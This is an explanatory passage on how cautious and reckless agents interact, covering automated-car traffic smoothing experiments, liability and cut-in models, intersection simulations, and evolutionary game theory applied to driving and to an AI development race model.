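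The main limit of the experiment is that nobody could overtake. Every driver was stuck behind the controlled car, directly or through the cars in between. Stern and colleagues warn that on a road with several lanes, a large gap may tempt others to change lanes, and lane changes can start new waves. (A driver who changes lane also leaves a gap behind, which may calm the old lane.)

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

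The CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities working with carmakers, tried the idea in rush-hour traffic near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. It put 100 cars with modified cruise control on Interstate 24, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes the test as the largest experiment of its kind to date.

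In the system described in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a central server combined reports from the fleet with commercial traffic data, which arrived about three minutes late, and sent each car a target speed. The car adjusted that target based on what its own sensors detected ahead. Cameras on roadside poles recorded the path of every vehicle along about four miles of the road.

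Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, followed one of the hundred cars through one wave as it drove in the third of four lanes. They compared the variance in speed, which measures how widely speeds differ from their average, among vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of the car with the variance among those behind it.

| Vehicles included behind the controlled car | Speed variance, compared with vehicles ahead |
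|---|---|
| **Up to 200 m** | 58% lower |
| **Up to 400 m** | 52% lower |
| **Up to 600 m** | 52% lower |
| **Up to 800 m** | 41% lower |
| **Up to 1,000 m** | 22% lower |
| **Up to 1,200 m** | 11% lower |
| **Up to 1,400 m** | 5% higher |

The car roughly halved the variance over the 600 metres behind it, but the benefit was gone by 1,400 metres. One would expect the benefit to fade like this if the human drivers behind the car kept amplifying small changes in speed until a new wave formed. (According to the paper's introduction, the halving extended 1.4 kilometres behind the car, but the paper's measurements contradict this.)

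The comparison involves one car and one wave, and a wave can weaken for other reasons. But the same wave passed unbroken through the leftmost lane, which had no controlled car, so the steady car probably caused the difference. However, if another car cut in close ahead, the controller could switch itself off, and the human driver then had to rebuild the gap before switching it back on.

Other controllers in the fleet were trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for good results. Berkeley AI Research's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) puts the energy saving around the controlled cars at 15–20%. That is well below the 42.5% fuel saving in the best run on the ring, but it comes from a real motorway where drivers could overtake.

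The hundred cars' share of the traffic is less clear. Hayat and colleagues expected 1–3%, while Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* gives about 5%. If a lane holds 40 cars per kilometre, the 600 metres that one controlled car can calm contain 24 cars, so calming the whole lane would require controlling roughly one car in 25, or 4%. The controlled cars would also have to be evenly spaced, which cars in ordinary traffic are not.

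Simulations can give much higher figures. In an example in *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022), automated cars had to make up 25% of the traffic to damp the waves. The share fell to about 8% if another 17% were human-driven cars that broadcast their movements, because the automated cars could then react to trouble further ahead. The share needed depends on how unstable the human driving is and how much information the controlled cars have.

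Human drivers can also cancel the benefit by adapting. Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, modelled a stretch of motorway where an entrance and an exit lie close together. Drivers going straight on can stay in the outer lane, among the cars joining and leaving, or move to the inner lane. If some automated cars move over to relieve the outer lane, it becomes quicker, and selfish human drivers who would have moved over stay where they are. As a result, total delay stayed the same over whole ranges of the automated cars' share of traffic, and fell only when that share crossed certain critical values. These thresholds concern delay, and the model does not include crashes.

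### Damping, blocking and imitation

A steady car can affect the drivers behind it in three ways. It can damp the variation in their speed, as described above. It can block them, because a reckless driver stuck behind a cautious one can't go any faster. They might also imitate it and leave longer gaps.

Nobody on the ring could overtake, so blocking and damping happened together. Blocking alone would have slowed everyone down, but in the first run the average speed rose from about 6.3 metres per second during the wave to 7.2, so damping must explain much of the improvement. On a motorway, a blocked driver can change lane, but this can be dangerous. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by Ji and Levinson that lane changes cause about 10% of crashes. The collision beside the Waymo that stopped on US 101 happened when a blocked driver tried to get round it.

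The ring experiment showed no sign of lasting imitation. When the trained driver went back to ordinary driving in the second run, hard braking returned to 9.43 events per vehicle-kilometre, almost exactly its earlier level. The experiment wasn't a fair test of imitation, because the researchers had told the other drivers to close any gap, and they couldn't have copied the steady car without disobeying.

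Of the three effects, these experiments give good evidence only for damping, and they show smoother traffic rather than fewer collisions. Less hard braking should mean fewer rear-end collisions, and Hayat and colleagues expected smoother traffic to be safer, but they measured speeds, and the runs on the ring lasted ten minutes at most. The insurance institute found that people probably rear-end Waymos less often than they rear-end one another. This offers only a little indirect support, because Waymos differ from human drivers in more than how smoothly they drive.

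### Moral hazard and the liability game

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when someone or something else reduces the risk. For example, a driver might glance at his phone because he trusts the automated car behind him to brake in time. This makes him more dangerous, but it differs from exploitation because he hasn't taken anyone's turn.

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models this as a game with three levels. Human drivers decide how carefully to drive, a manufacturer decides how careful its automated cars will be, and a lawmaker decides how to divide the cost of a crash. The manufacturer anticipates how drivers will respond, and the lawmaker anticipates how both will respond.

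The model represents each vehicle's caution as a number, its care level, which stands for a human driver's attention or the quality of an automated car's sensors. When two vehicles meet, more care by either makes a crash less likely and less severe. A human driver chooses the care level that minimises the effort of being careful plus her expected share of the crash losses. The less careful party pays the larger share. If the law holds both to the same standard and one driver takes half as much care as the other, she pays two thirds of the loss.

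In the base case, the probability of a crash is 1/(10 × combined care + 1). Solving the driver's problem with the base-case functions gives the following results.

| Care level of the other vehicle | Driver's best care level | Chance of a crash | Chance if the driver hadn't relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.61 (another human driver)** | 0.61 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| **1.0 (automated)** | 0.50 | 6.3% | 5.9% |
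| **1.5 (automated)** | 0.32 | 5.2% | 4.5% |

The driver relaxes because extra care gains her less when the other vehicle is already careful. Raising her care level from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the chance of a crash by about half a percentage point if the other vehicle's level is 0.6, but by only 0.2 of a point if that level is 1.5. Her reduced care cancels about a fifth of the safety that the more careful automated car could have provided.

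The manufacturer chooses one care level for its whole fleet, knowing that human drivers will adapt to it. It pays for the sensors, all the losses when two of its cars collide, and its share of the losses when one of them collides with a human driver. Di and colleagues assume that a given level of care costs an automated car less than a person, and that sensors get cheaper as the automated share grows. In the base case, the manufacturer buys better sensors as that share rises to 70%, because having more cars on the road means it has more crashes to pay for. Human drivers take less care around those cars as the share rises. Above 70%, sensor costs matter more, so the manufacturer buys slightly worse sensors and human drivers take slightly more care. The total crash rate falls throughout, so moral hazard among human drivers never outweighs the safety benefit of the automated cars.

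If the manufacturer instead cares mainly about the cost of sensors, its cars are less careful than human drivers, who respond by becoming more careful around them. Even so, until automated cars make up about 40% of traffic, the roads are more dangerous than they were without them. In this model, reckless automated cars do more harm than human drivers who become less careful.

Separating automated and human-driven vehicles doesn't necessarily help either. With separate lanes, the manufacturer no longer has to worry about collisions with human drivers, so it chooses a lower care level. When fewer than about 60% of vehicles are automated, the total crash rate is higher with separate lanes than in mixed traffic.

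### How the liability rule changes the result

The lawmaker sets the standard of care for human drivers relative to the standard for automated cars. Di and colleagues call the ratio k. A k above 1 is stricter on human drivers, and a k below 1 on the manufacturer. Suppose a human driver with a care level of 0.32 collides with an automated car whose level is 1.5. She pays 48% of the loss if k is 0.2, 82% if k is 1, and 96% if k is 5. A high k therefore gives human drivers more reason to be careful and the manufacturer less.

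The lawmaker in the model tries to minimise the combined cost of care and crashes. The best rule is stricter on human drivers when automated cars are in the minority, and stricter on the manufacturer once automated cars pass half of the traffic. While automated cars make up less than half of traffic, the best rule leads to slightly more crashes than a rule that treats both sides equally, which the lawmaker accepts to save on the cost of care.

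In another version, people buy fewer automated cars if those cars cause larger crash losses. With k at 0.2, the manufacturer chose a high care level and human drivers chose a low one. Automated cars reached 36% of the market, compared with 28% when k was 5. The crash rate was also lower with k at 0.2 than with k at 5 or under the lawmaker's best rule. A liability rule can therefore encourage moral hazard and still produce the fewest crashes, as long as it makes automated cars careful enough and common enough.

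The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, because all of the percentages depend on functions that Di and colleagues chose partly so that the game would have a single solution. They also tried to match the crash rate between human drivers to a study that recorded 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents, but they give this rate as 0.08 when it is 0.008. As a result, human drivers in the base case crash about ten times as often as they did in the data.

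A possibly more important assumption is that drivers always know whether they are meeting an automated car and treat other human drivers exactly as they did before. Real drivers who get used to automated cars compensating for their mistakes might become careless around everyone. The model leaves out the danger this would pose to cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers who can't react as fast as an automated car.

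### What real drivers do

Di and colleagues cite an earlier model by Chatterjee and Davis in which drivers react more slowly and follow more closely as the share of automated vehicles grows, which offsets part of the fall in rear-end crashes. That model is also game-theoretic, so it can't show how people actually behave.

In the field test by Soni and colleagues, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of the "automated" car. This fits moral hazard, but it fits exploitation equally well, because a driver who pulls out into a short gap both takes less care and makes the other car brake. The lane changes recorded around real Waymos showed no such tendency toward smaller gaps.

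Both studies looked at single encounters. Moral hazard that built up over months would appear in the crash records of human drivers in places where automated cars had become common, including crashes that involved no automated car. The insurance institute's comparison can't reveal it, because the baseline was human drivers in the same cities. If those drivers had become more careless, their crash rate would have risen and Waymo would have looked safer by comparison.

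## How results change as the cautious share grows

How often exploitation happens and how often caution prevents a crash depend on which types of agents meet. Suppose agents meet in random pairs and a fraction x of them are cautious. Both agents in an encounter are cautious with probability x², and both are reckless with probability (1 − x)². The probability of a mixed encounter is 2x(1 − x), because either agent may be the cautious one.

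| Cautious share | Both cautious | Mixed | Both reckless | Chance that a cautious agent meets a reckless one next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1% | 18% | 81% | 90% |
| **50%** | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| **90%** | 81% | 18% | 1% | 10% |

As the cautious share grows, encounters between two reckless agents become rarer. Mixed encounters, the only kind in which a reckless agent can exploit a cautious one, become more common until the share reaches one half, then less common. Each cautious agent is worst off when the share is smallest, because nearly every agent it meets is reckless. Raising the share from 10% to 50% therefore increases total exploitation on the road but reduces it for each cautious car.

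Whether the middle is a bad place to be depends on how much harm a mixed encounter does. Let a be the average harm when two reckless agents meet and b the average harm in a mixed encounter, and suppose that two cautious agents do each other no harm. The average harm per encounter is then

a(1 − x)² + 2bx(1 − x)

While nearly everyone is reckless, adding cautious agents mostly turns reckless pairs into mixed ones, so total harm rises at first only if a mixed encounter does more harm (b) than a reckless one (a). On the one-lane bridge, caution helps from the first cautious driver onwards, because a mixed encounter delays one driver by twenty seconds, whereas two reckless drivers crash. If a mixed encounter instead does twice as much harm as a reckless one, total harm rises by a third, peaks when a third of the agents are cautious, and returns to its starting level when two thirds are. That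 return point is a performance threshold, and in general it lies at a cautious share of 2(b − a)/(2b − a). When a model shows total harm rising before it falls, it is worth asking why its mixed encounters do so much harm.

### A driver decides whether to cut in

In the best-developed model of this kind, encounters between human drivers and automated cars are harmful because the drivers exploit the cars. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) considers a human driver deciding whether to squeeze in front of a car in the next lane. It treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first, knowing how the other will respond. The driver knows that an automated car will brake to restore a safe distance, but expects a human driver to hold their speed.

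Song's simulated driver plans ten seconds ahead, weighing the speed to be gained against the effort of the manoeuvre and a penalty for being too close to the other car. In front of an automated car, the penalty lasts only a second or two, because the car brakes and the gap opens up again. The driver therefore accepts gaps as short as 12 metres. In front of a human driver, the penalty lasts the full ten seconds, and the driver needs about 23 metres. Song calls the range between the two an "exploitation window". (At 108 kilometres an hour, the model's speed on an empty road, a car covers 12 metres in 0.4 seconds.)

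To get from one cut-in to a whole road, Song treats traffic as a fluid. A car that changes lane disturbs the cars behind it, and they slow down as if the road held more vehicles than it does. Friction is the fraction by which this apparent density exceeds the real one. The part that comes from exploitation is

friction = human share × automated share × chance that a gap falls in the window × (duration of the disturbance × speed ÷ length of road)

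The first two factors are probabilities that depend on the mix of cars on the road. If x is now the automated share, the driver changing lanes is human with probability 1 − x, and the car in the next lane is automated with probability x. A human therefore changes lanes next to an automated car in x(1 − x) of encounters, which is 9% when the automated share is 10%, 25% at 50% and 9% again at 90%. Mixed encounters are twice as frequent, because they also include automated cars changing lanes next to human drivers.

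Song then simulated two kilometres of road on which cars change lane along a 500-metre stretch. The road could carry about 1,400 vehicles an hour with only human drivers, and about 1,300, or 7% fewer, when half the cars were automated. In heavy traffic, the queue reached the start of the road after about 400 seconds, compared with 600 when nobody exploited the automated cars. Capacity was lowest when about 45% of cars were automated, and it rose above the human-only level only when the automated share passed 85%.

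The product x(1 − x) alone would put the minimum at exactly 50%, and capacity would return to its starting level only when no human drivers were left. Ordinary lane changes, which also cause friction in the model, must account for the difference between these values and those last two figures. Song assumes that automated cars need at least as large a gap as human drivers before they change lane. If they need a larger one, they change lane less often, and this background friction falls as their share grows. The gain past 85% would then come from automated cars staying in lane, since the remaining human drivers cut in as readily as before.

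### How much of the 7% to believe

Song's model assumes that every human driver recognises automated cars and is willing to exploit them. If only half did, the exploitation term would halve, and the loss of capacity would fall by roughly half. The model's drivers also accept about half the usual gap in front of an automated car. In the Dutch field test by Soni and colleagues, drivers who had read a flattering note about the car accepted gaps only about 14% shorter than before, though they were pulling out of a parking lot rather than changing lanes. Lane changes recorded around real Waymos showed no sign of the effect.

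The automated cars always yield, but only a third of the Waymos in the same dataset slowed down to make room. A driver who wasn't sure the car would brake would want a longer gap, which would narrow the window by raising its lower end.

The result also depends heavily on how long each cut-in disturbs the traffic. Song assumes 20 seconds, compared with 2 for an ordinary lane change. The manoeuvre usually takes 2 to 4 seconds, but Song reasonably argues that the braking behind it lasts much longer in heavy traffic. Still, the 20 seconds is an assumption, not a measurement. The loss of capacity is only about 1% if the disturbance lasts 5 seconds, and about 9% if it lasts 25.

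The simulation also leaves out human drivers cutting in on one another, which Song's full formula includes, and this makes all-human traffic look better than it should. For cut-ins on automated vehicles, the capacity runs use a wider range of gaps than Song derived, from 10 metres to the 30 metres a driver wants for an ordinary lane change. At 30 vehicles per kilometre, Song's formula puts 36% of gaps in that range and 10% between 23 and 30 metres, where a human would cut in on another human. If both kinds of cut-in were counted, the share of encounters that end in one would rise from 10% in all-human traffic to 11% when half the vehicles are automated. Without cut-ins between humans, it rises from zero to 9%. Most of the deterioration may therefore come from leaving those cut-ins out.

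Song has not yet calibrated the model against recorded traffic and lists this as future work. The model treats traffic as a fluid, with no individual vehicles that could collide, so it measures flow but not crashes. Crashes might also be most common at middle shares, because squeezing into a 12-metre gap at speed is dangerous, but they might be milder there because the traffic is slower.

### Intersections, roundabouts and ramps

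The critical share differs in other simulations. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025) simulated a four-way intersection with twelve lanes, where a program trained by reinforcement learning controlled the lights and the use of lanes. They ran the simulation 20 times at each share of automated vehicles. They counted safety violations using time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. The overall score combines several goals, including delay and safety, and a score closer to zero is better.

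| Automated share | Total delay, seconds | Safety violations | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 3,381 | 5,540 | −344 |
| **20%** | 2,931 | 5,025 | −384 |
| **40%** | 3,207 | 4,817 | −472 |
| **60%** | 3,088 | 4,931 | −342 |
| **80%** | 3,172 | 4,990 | −425 |
| **100%** | 3,307 | 5,417 | −414 |

Sekar and Nezamoddini conclude that performance improves until the share of automated cars reaches about 60% and then levels off, and they suggest that 60% is a critical threshold. The averages give this little support. Delay was lowest at 20%. Violations were fewest at 40%, but that share also had the worst score. The score was best at 60%, but it was practically the same with no automated cars.

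The runs also varied widely. At 40%, the number of violations had a standard deviation of 1,570, so the average of 20 runs is uncertain by about 350 either way. The averages for 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% differ by less than that. It is fairly plausible that having some automated cars made this intersection safer than having none, but the data can't show which share was best.

The automated cars here are also hard to describe as cautious. They follow 0.8 seconds behind the car ahead, compared with 1.5 seconds for the human drivers, and rely on reacting in a tenth of a second. Sekar and Nezamoddini don't describe any human drivers taking advantage of them. So even if a dip at 40% were real, it wouldn't be evidence of exploitation.

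In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2025) simulated a two-lane roundabout without traffic lights. They counted a near-miss when one vehicle reached a spot less than a second after another had left it. The near-miss rate was between 1.0% and 3.7% when 20% to 33% of vehicles were automated. It was 3.7% at a 43% share, about 3.2% at shares up to 57%, and 0.9% at 67% and above.

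The drop at high shares is clearer than the slight rise in the middle, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the complexity of mixed traffic. Their 50% case had only four automated and four human-driven vehicles, so swapping one vehicle would have changed the share by 12.5 percentage points. They also report the near-miss rate in fully automated traffic as zero in one place and 1.0% in another, a discrepancy larger than the difference in near-miss rates between the 43% and 57% shares.

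The software that planned the cars' movements affected the collision rate far more than the share of automated cars did. With half the cars automated, the rate was 2% with Lin and colleagues' own planner and 33% with a rival planner based on a Stackelberg game. Automating all the cars only lowered the rate with their own planner from 2% to zero.

More caution reduced collisions in one case and increased them in another. When the planner kept at least three metres from other vehicles instead of two, collisions fell from 2% to 1%, though the cars strayed further from their intended paths. Another version of the planner treated human drivers in both lanes as equally unpredictable, which made it too cautious, and collisions rose to 11%. Lin and colleagues attribute the increase to hesitation and deadlock. In the earlier formula, this means that two cautious cars can also harm each other, or a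 third car, if neither moves.

*Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving* (Yan, König and Burgard, 2024) addresses the problem of automated cars that follow the rules so strictly that they hold up traffic where roads merge or cross. As an illustration of how quickly such delays can grow, suppose that cars on a motorway pass the end of a ramp at random, one every three seconds on average. A driver who needs a four-second gap to join will wait about four seconds on average, while a driver who needs eight seconds will wait about 32. If another car arrives on the ramp every 20 seconds, drivers who need four-second gaps can join as fast as they arrive, but drivers who need eight-second gaps will form a queue that keeps growing.

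Yan and colleagues trained automated cars to cooperate where ramps join motorways. A car already on the motorway can give up speed or its lane to open a gap for a car on the ramp. A higher share of cars that readily give way can therefore lengthen the queue if those cars are on the ramp, or shorten it if they are on the motorway. Yan and colleagues' method relies on lower-level software to prevent collisions, so it addresses traffic flow but not whether the roads would be safer.

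### Who drives next to whom

The arithmetic of random encounters fails if cars of one type tend to travel together. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, describe the order of cars in a lane with a clustering number, O. When O is 0, the order is random. When it is 1, every car is of the same type as the one in front, and when it is negative, the two types tend to alternate. The proportion of neighbouring pairs that are mixed is then

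2x(1 − x)(1 − O)

When half the cars are automated, 50% of neighbouring pairs are mixed if the order is random, 20% if O is 0.6, and 80% if O is −0.6. Two roads with the same share of automated cars can therefore differ fourfold in how many neighbouring pairs are mixed.

To make the driving realistic, Lyu and colleagues fitted a car-following model to more than ten million four-second pieces of recorded driving from Waymo, Lyft and other sources. Compared with human drivers, the automated cars left longer gaps at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) and shorter ones at 20 and 30 metres per second, so adding them reduced the flow of slow traffic and increased the flow of faster traffic. No single share of automated cars marks the point where automation starts to help, because the same share can improve flow on an open motorway and reduce it in a queue.

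Clustering the automated cars recovered some of the lost flow in slow traffic, because they left particularly long gaps when they followed human drivers. But it also made waves worse. Unlike the purpose-built controllers that damped waves on the ring and on Interstate 24, the automated cars in these recordings often amplified slow changes in speed a little, and a row of them multiplied the effect.

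Changes in speed grew most at 10 metres per second with many automated cars close together. In the worst 5% of those simulated lines of 100 vehicles, a change grew to at least about 3.5 times its original size, which takes a gain of only 1.3% per vehicle. At 30 metres per second, changes grew by less than about 5% over the whole line.

Lyu and colleagues simulated a single lane without lane changes, so their results, even combined with Song's model, don't show that grouping automated cars protects them from cut-ins. A human driver in the next lane can cut into a group as easily as in front of a lone automated car. Grouping would help only if it also kept human drivers out of the neighbouring lane.

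### The temperament of the human drivers

A penetration rate also doesn't account for differences among human drivers. If 20% of cars are automated and cautious, and half of the human drivers are cautious too, the cautious share is 60%.

In *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact…*, Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026) simulated a road with traffic lights in South Carolina. They mainly studied an attack on the radio link that tells automated cars when the lights will change, but they also ran the simulation without the attack. They gave the human drivers one of four temperaments. On average, the most cautious drivers stayed two seconds behind the car ahead, and they never ignored another driver's right of way. The most aggressive stayed 0.8 seconds behind and had a 40% chance of ignoring right of way.

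Without interference, hard braking was 13 times as common among the most aggressive drivers as among the most cautious. The rate of rear-end close calls, in which a car was less than 1.5 seconds from hitting the one ahead, was 18 times as high. Temperament was much more weakly linked to close calls between crossing vehicles. Some of the rear-end difference comes from the set-up, because Bello and colleagues made drivers aggressive partly by shortening their gaps, and short gaps produce rear-end close calls. Still, the effect is far larger than the 13% fall in violations that Sekar and Nezamoddini found between no automated cars and 40%. A city that measures only its share of automated cars could easily miss the larger effect of driver temperament on crash risk.

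All the human drivers in each run had the same temperament, so the simulation can't show what happens when cautious and aggressive people share a road, or how many cautious people it takes to make that road safer.

In the same runs, a growing automated share also worsened results by crowding the one radio channel that all the cars used. At a share of 10%, 61% of the messages about the traffic lights got through, compared with 26% at 90%. As a result, automated cars ran red lights more often, even though nobody was exploiting them and the human drivers had not become more reckless.

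### Why the critical shares differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since the share that gives the shortest delay may not give the fewest close calls. More of it comes from different assumptions about how automated cars drive. Lyu and colleagues note that studies often find improvements when they assume that cars cooperate and keep short gaps, while tests of commercial systems have found long gaps, delayed responses and growing traffic waves. In their own recordings, much of the fast automated driving may come from motorways and much of the slow driving from cities, so an apparent effect of speed may partly be an effect of location.

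The models also differ in how their human drivers behave. Song's is the only one of these simulations in which people deliberately exploit automated cars, which is why its worst point is near one half. The figures of 45%, 60% and 85% are specific to their models, so a planner would have to check how the cars and people on a real road behave before applying any of them there.

These are also only performance thresholds. The researchers set every share themselves, so none of the simulations shows caution spreading by itself. In Song's model, the incentives work against its spread. A human driver looking for a place to cut in finds an automated car, which will brake, one time in ten when 10% of cars are automated and nine times in ten when 90% are. The road carries more traffic at 90% than it did at the start, but a human driver also has more to gain from recklessness.

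## When caution spreads and when it dies out

On real roads and in real markets, the share of cautious agents changes as people replace their cars, companies retune their software and traders drop strategies that lose money. If cautious agents are doing better than reckless ones, more agents become cautious. This changes how often agents meet each type, which in turn affects which behaviour does better.

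### Copying what pays

Biologists were the first to work out the mathematics of this feedback. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces it to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who studied contests between animals in 1973. An animal whose behaviour pays leaves more offspring that behave the same way. For people, companies and software, the usual assumption is imitation: every so often an agent compares its results with another agent's, and it tends to switch if the other has done better. In a large population, this leads to the *replicator equation*:

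rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (average payoff of cautious agents − average payoff of reckless agents)

Here x is the share of agents that are cautious. The factor x(1 − x) is small when nearly all agents behave alike, because an agent then rarely meets a different one to copy. This factor affects how fast the share changes but not the direction, which depends only on which type of agent earns more.

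If agents meet at random, a cautious agent meets another cautious agent with probability x, so it averages xR + (1 − x)S. A reckless agent averages xT + (1 − x)P. The advantage of being cautious is therefore

x(R − T) − (1 − x)(P − S)

R − T is what an agent gains by being cautious towards a cautious agent, and P − S is what it loses by being cautious towards a reckless one. The gains and losses balance when the cautious share is

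x* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Whether the population moves towards this balance point or away from it depends on the signs of R − T and P − S.

| Game | R − T | P − S | What happens to caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Negative | Positive | Dies out from any starting share |
| **Chicken** | Negative | Negative | Settles at x*, alongside recklessness |
| **Stag Hunt** | Positive | Positive | Spreads from above x*, dies out from below it |
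| **Harmony game** | Positive | Negative | Takes over from any starting share |

The one-lane bridge shows how the two behaviours can coexist. Suppose two cautious drivers lose five seconds each to hesitation, a cautious driver who meets a reckless one loses 20, the reckless one loses nothing, and a crash is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds. The two behaviours then do equally well when 99.5% of drivers are cautious. Above that share, drivers do better by barging across, because the oncoming driver will almost certainly stop. Below it, the danger of a crash outweighs the time saved. There is no threshold beyond which caution sustains itself, so a campaign that made every driver cautious would have to continue indefinitely. Once it stopped, a few drivers would find that they did better by being reckless. If a crash were only as bad as losing 100 seconds, the cautious share would settle at 94%.

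In a Stag Hunt, x* is a true adoption threshold, as it is in any game where it pays to match the other agent, such as the choice between driving at 50 and 70 kilometres an hour on a quiet road. With the payoffs given earlier (R = 1, S = 0, T = 0 and P = 2), x* is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. Such a system is *bistable*, meaning it has two self-sustaining states and the outcome depends on where it started.

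### How conditional caution creates a threshold

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, a reckless agent earns exactly 1 more on average than a cautious one, no matter how many agents are cautious. Caution therefore dies out, even though each agent would earn 3 if all were cautious and earns only 1 when all are reckless.

If cautious agents stop giving way to reckless ones, and a reckless agent loses 2 each time as a result, T falls from 4 to 2. R − T is then 1 and P − S is also 1, so the threshold x* is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. If the loss is 3, T falls to 1 and x* is 1/(2 + 1), or one third. In general, the threshold is 1/L for any loss L greater than 1.

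Conditional caution can create an adoption threshold because a reckless agent suffers the loss more often as cautious agents become more common. Unconditional caution has no such threshold, since its spread only gives reckless agents more chances to exploit it.

The example leaves out the cautious agent's own loss when it confronts a reckless one. When two drivers stop nose to nose on the bridge, both lose time, and the cautious one may lose as much as the other. If each confrontation lowers the cautious agent's payoff by 1, S falls to −1, and one threshold rises from one half to two thirds and the other from one third to one half. A cautious agent may also leave the confrontations to others. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes such free-riders in a model where punishing a rival also slows the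 punisher.

Caution can spread without a special penalty when agents meet repeatedly. Suppose each pair meets ten times, and a conditionally cautious agent starts cautiously and then copies the other's last move. Two such agents get 30 each. A reckless agent that meets one gets 13, from 4 in the first meeting and 1 in each of the other nine, while the conditional agent gets 9. Two reckless agents get 10 each. The threshold is therefore (10 − 9)/((30 − 13) + (10 − 9)), or 1/18, so caution can spread once about 6% of agents are conditionally cautious. With only two meetings, the threshold is one half.

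This requires agents to recognise one another, though. Two strangers at a junction will probably never meet again, and an online agent with a bad record may be able to come back under a new name.

### Why a threshold of one half matters

The replicator equation leaves no room for luck, which can matter a great deal among a few dozen companies. To include it, researchers let one agent at a time compare itself with another chosen at random. It switches to the other's behaviour with probability

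1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

If both earn the same, the probability of copying is one half. β measures how strongly agents respond to payoffs. At zero they copy at random, and at high values they almost always copy whoever earns more. Very occasionally, an agent also tries the other behaviour at random.

In an all-reckless population, a lone cautious agent usually switches to recklessness. Occasionally, though, chance pushes the cautious share above x*, and caution then spreads through the rest of the population because it has the higher payoff. An all-cautious population can turn reckless in the same way if chance pushes the reckless share above 1 − x*. When x* is below one half, caution needs a smaller share to take over than recklessness does, so the population is cautious more of the time in the long run. Caution is then called *risk-dominant*. The condition is equivalent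 to R + S > T + P, which also means that caution is the better choice for an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to be cautious or reckless.

The next table applies this to the worked example, for 100 agents with a β of 0.1 and very rare experiments.

| Loss imposed on a reckless agent | Adoption threshold | Time the population spends cautious |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 67% | 6% |
| **2** | 50% | 45% |
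| **3** | 33% | 99% |

(The middle figure is slightly below half because an agent never meets itself, which matters a little in a small population.)

A fairly small change in the penalty therefore has a very large effect on the long-run outcome, but that outcome can take a very long time to arrive. In a population of a million, or one whose members respond strongly to payoffs, chance may carry the population past the threshold so rarely that nobody would ever see it happen. The starting share then decides the outcome, as it does in the replicator equation.

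### The AI race model

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, apply these ideas to companies racing to develop AI. Two developers must each complete a number of steps. A safe developer pays for precautions and works at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and works at speed s > 1, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize, and developers who finish together share it. Each step also earns some market income.

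In a short race, the prize is worth so much more than the other income that one can ignore the rest. Measure payoffs per unit of time, in units that give two safe developers 1 each. The payoffs are then:

- R = 1.
- S is about 0, because a safe developer loses to an unsafe one.
- T = 2s(1 − p). The unsafe developer gets the whole prize instead of half, and gets it s times as fast, but keeps it only if there is no disaster.
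- P = s(1 − p), because two unsafe developers share the prize.

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the disaster risk, p, is above 1 − 1/s, where s is an unsafe developer's speed relative to a safe one's. Safety is risk-dominant if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). Between these two values, developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but imitation favours unsafe development. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, this dilemma zone runs from a disaster risk of 0.50 to 0.83.

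With the same payoffs, the formula for the balance point gives an adoption threshold of s(1 − p)/(1 − s(1 − p)). This threshold is below 100% only when p is above 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.75 when s is 2.

| Disaster risk | Game | Adoption threshold for safety |
|---|---|---|
| **0.60** | Prisoner's Dilemma | None |
| **0.70** | Prisoner's Dilemma | None |
| **0.80** | Stag Hunt | 67% |
| **0.83** | Stag Hunt | 50% |
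| **0.90** | Stag Hunt | 25% |

In the dilemma zone, the effect of a temporary push toward safety therefore depends on the level of risk. At a risk of 0.80, a push that made three quarters of developers safe could be enough, because safe developers would then do better than unsafe ones and safety might sustain itself for a long time. At 0.60, developers would start drifting back to unsafe behavior as soon as the push ended.

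These disaster risks are high mainly because the model counts only the developers' own payoffs. At double speed, it favours skipping precautions unless there is at least an even chance of losing everything. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the safe rival, but the boundaries for a short race stayed the same, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. If the model counted harm to the public, universal safety would become the better outcome at a lower disaster risk. The upper boundary would not move, because it depends on what developers themselves gain and lose, so the dilemma zone would be wider than Han and colleagues calculate.

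More competitors also widen the range. With five developers instead of two, the upper boundary at double speed rises from 0.83 to 0.96, because it is more likely that at least one is unsafe and takes the prize.

Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival. In a short race, this strategy doesn't change the boundaries, because a rival that gets ahead in the first round stays ahead and copying it afterwards doesn't win the prize.

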